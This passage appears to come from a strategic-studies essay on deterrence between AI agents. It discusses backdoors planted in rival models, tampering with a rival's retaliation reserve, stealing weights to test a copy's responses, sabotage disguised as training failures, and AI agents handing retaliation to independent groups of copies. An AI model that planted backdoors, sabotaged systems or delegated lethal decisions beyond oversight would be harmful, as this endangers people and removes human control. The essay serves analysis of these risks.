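The table also shows why A might gain from a false alarm. Delaney suggests that China could stop the United States from trusting American models with sensitive work by planting backdoors in them, or merely by saying it had. But A could say this without having planted any, so B has little reason to believe it without proof. A could trigger a real backdoor as proof, but doing so would probably expose it.

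Faults that B can't repair quickly may be an exception. Gartzke and Lindsay say that an attacker could reveal an implant in hard-to-reach hardware and still use it as a threat for a while. A backdoor from an agent's initial training may be similar, because it can take a long time to remove.

Tampering can also make A more willing to attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

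V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a fixed cost. If I is zero and D is 100, raising π from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the necessary prize from 100 to about 11. A hidden fault in B's reserve might have this effect without B noticing any change. A crisis is also when the stakes are high, which in Axelrod and Iliev's model is the time to use a weakness that A has been saving.

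### How people behaved in a nuclear wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested how people would respond to such weaknesses. The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour took control of a border region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

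The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit card, a vulnerability card, both or neither. Teams with the exploit card learned that they could hack the neighbour's nuclear command network, with a high probability of cutting off its ability to launch. Teams with the vulnerability card learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. Both cards listed the duration of the effect as unclear.

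| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert in the first crisis | Used the exploit in the first crisis | Used the exploit in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About 23% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None provided | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | None provided | 0% |

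No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on nuclear alert, and the teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. Many theorists had expected vulnerability to make states strike early, before they lost the use of their weapons, but there was no evidence of this in the game.

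The exploit made teams more aggressive. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on hacking the command network, 19 combined hacking with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned other attacks alone. Players trusted the exploit more than the card justified. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the exploit still planned such an attack.

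Vulnerability also raised the risk of an accidental nuclear launch over time, because many teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by letting junior commanders launch the weapons or by automating the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had only hacked the command network.

The nuclear results depend on few cases. Only 9 per cent of teams, at most ten, used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could come from a handful of decisions. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be, and no opponent responded to what the teams did.

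The exploit cards put players in much the same position as agent A after it has tampered with B. The vulnerability cards are a poorer match for B, because the teams that held them knew about their weakness. An owner unaware of the tampering would think like a team with no vulnerability, without the doubts that made the vulnerable teams cautious.

### Would AI agents behave like the players?

Schneider and colleagues cite a theory that humans evolved to be overconfident because it helped them survive. AI agents did not evolve this way, but they learn from human writing. Rendall and colleagues quote James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, warning that military AI will absorb the biases of the states and people that design it. They also accept that AI might decide more rationally than people. The players' overconfidence may not carry over to AI agents, so an owner should test for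 it rather than assume either result.

An AI agent may also lack the players' restraint, or may not extend it to weapons that people haven't learned to fear. Even in the second crisis, most teams refused to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and one compared doing so to crossing the Rubicon.

The pressure to delegate seems the part of the wargame most likely to hold for AI agents, because it depends less on psychology. An agent that thinks it could lose its command channel has a practical reason to let separate groups of copies retaliate on their own, whether or not it feels anything like fear.

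Fearon's theory is about rational players, so it should apply to AI agents at least as well as to people. Two rational players with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. Similar AI agents might come closer to this than rival governments do, and would then disagree about the outcome only because each had secrets.

Rendall and colleagues note that AI strength is harder to count than planes or missiles. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to AI, similarly says that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not what is running inside it. A spy in the rival's project could find out. That might prevent a miscalculation, or it might reveal something alarming enough to start a war.

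Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to a conflict between AI systems and people. He argues that scores on AI tests don't translate into a chance of winning a war. This would also make it hard for two AI agents to judge each other. He also argues that AI systems and people may interpret the same evidence differently, though that would matter less between two agents built in similar ways.

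### Could a thief use a stolen copy to predict retaliation?

If A stole B's weights, it could run a copy through simulated attacks to see whether the copy retaliates. This is attractive because A learns very little from B's statements. Fearon shows that if B risks nothing by making an announcement, it will say whatever makes A demand least, so A should ignore the announcement. To be convincing, B has to do something that a less determined agent would avoid, such as mobilising its forces, which can itself make war more likely. A copy has no such reason to bluff if it believes the attack is real.

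We can only infer whether this would strengthen or weaken deterrence. Suppose A gains 10 from an attack if B does not retaliate, and loses 100 if B does. A should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Assume for now that the test always gives the right answer.

If A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B would retaliate, it won't attack without first testing whether B would. If it can run that test, there is an 80 per cent chance that it learns B wouldn't retaliate and attacks. But if A thinks the chance of retaliation is only 5 per cent, it will attack even without a test, and a test would stop it in exactly the cases where B would have retaliated.

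So testing weakens deterrence that depends on doubt, but strengthens deterrence where A wrongly thinks a real threat is empty. Nuclear deterrence has depended heavily on doubt. Gartzke and Lindsay observe that nuclear states have to keep their threats ambiguous because carrying them out could be suicidal. An agent in that position would lose a lot if its rival could see what the agent would do.

A real test would be far less reliable than this. The stolen copy differs from B's working copies, and it may also detect that the attack is simulated. B may have retrained its agents since the theft, or given the decision to a separate system outside the weights. Repeated runs may also give different answers. If A trusted the test as readily as the wargame's players trusted their exploits, it might attack an agent that would certainly retaliate.

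If B learns of the theft, it can change its rules for retaliation and announce the change. A has no reason to believe the announcement, but it also can't rely on its old copy, so some of the original doubt returns. An agent that reliably retaliates might even want its rival to run the test, but a rival with the weights could also search them for a way to stop the retaliation.

### Can open threats of sabotage keep the peace?

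One proposal would use the threat of compromise to prevent a dangerous race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They expect the others to sabotage such a project first, and think the prospect of this could deter everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and set out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

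1. Spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Stealing the weights or secretly degrading the training.
3. Openly hacking data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physically attacking those data centres or power plants.
5. Escalating to wider hostilities, including threats to other assets.

Theft and tampering share the second step but affect a rivalry differently. A country that steals the model becomes stronger and may no longer feel a need to stop the project, while one that degrades the training only gains time and may have to do it again.

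Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60 per cent that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and 60 per cent that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that the scheme would work as described. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how the chance of success falls when several steps must all go right.

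The threat may also be too weak. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would also have to pay to protect the project, and that each attack would be a warning of worse to come. They add that their scheme relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need a secure second strike.

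*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race whose winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser can't launch a second strike. If the winner instead loses control of its AI, both are ruined. Waiting therefore offers none of the safety it offers in a nuclear standoff.

Delaney also notes that a country could add computing power so gradually that its rival never saw a clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague limits can still deter, and that they do propose one fairly clear limit, fully automated AI research.

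Gartzke and Lindsay's argument raises a deeper problem for the first steps of the ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to commit sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also recommend disguising some sabotage as ordinary failures of AI training. A developer that blames bad luck won't feel threatened. If the saboteur reveals its method, the developer can block it. A general reputation for skilled hacking might deter somewhat, but only open force, such as missiles, can be displayed in detail without losing much of its effect.

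The scheme also works only if everyone stays vulnerable to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers this scheme to an American race should avoid the highest level of AI security.

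Leaving systems open to a rival may be tolerable for a project still in training, but it is much riskier for an agent that already commands forces. If B leaves its systems open so that A can stop it from building something dangerous, A can use the same openings to disable the copies B needs for retaliation. B could reduce this risk by keeping those copies on separate, better-protected systems, but A would then want proof that B wasn't also training a new model there.

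Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors for this kind of check, though they describe the idea as speculative. An inspector would examine the code and commands on site and tell the rival only whether the owner was keeping to the agreed limits. Two agents in conflict would also need an inspector that both trusted. A rival that tampered with the inspector could make B's promises look false or its own look true.
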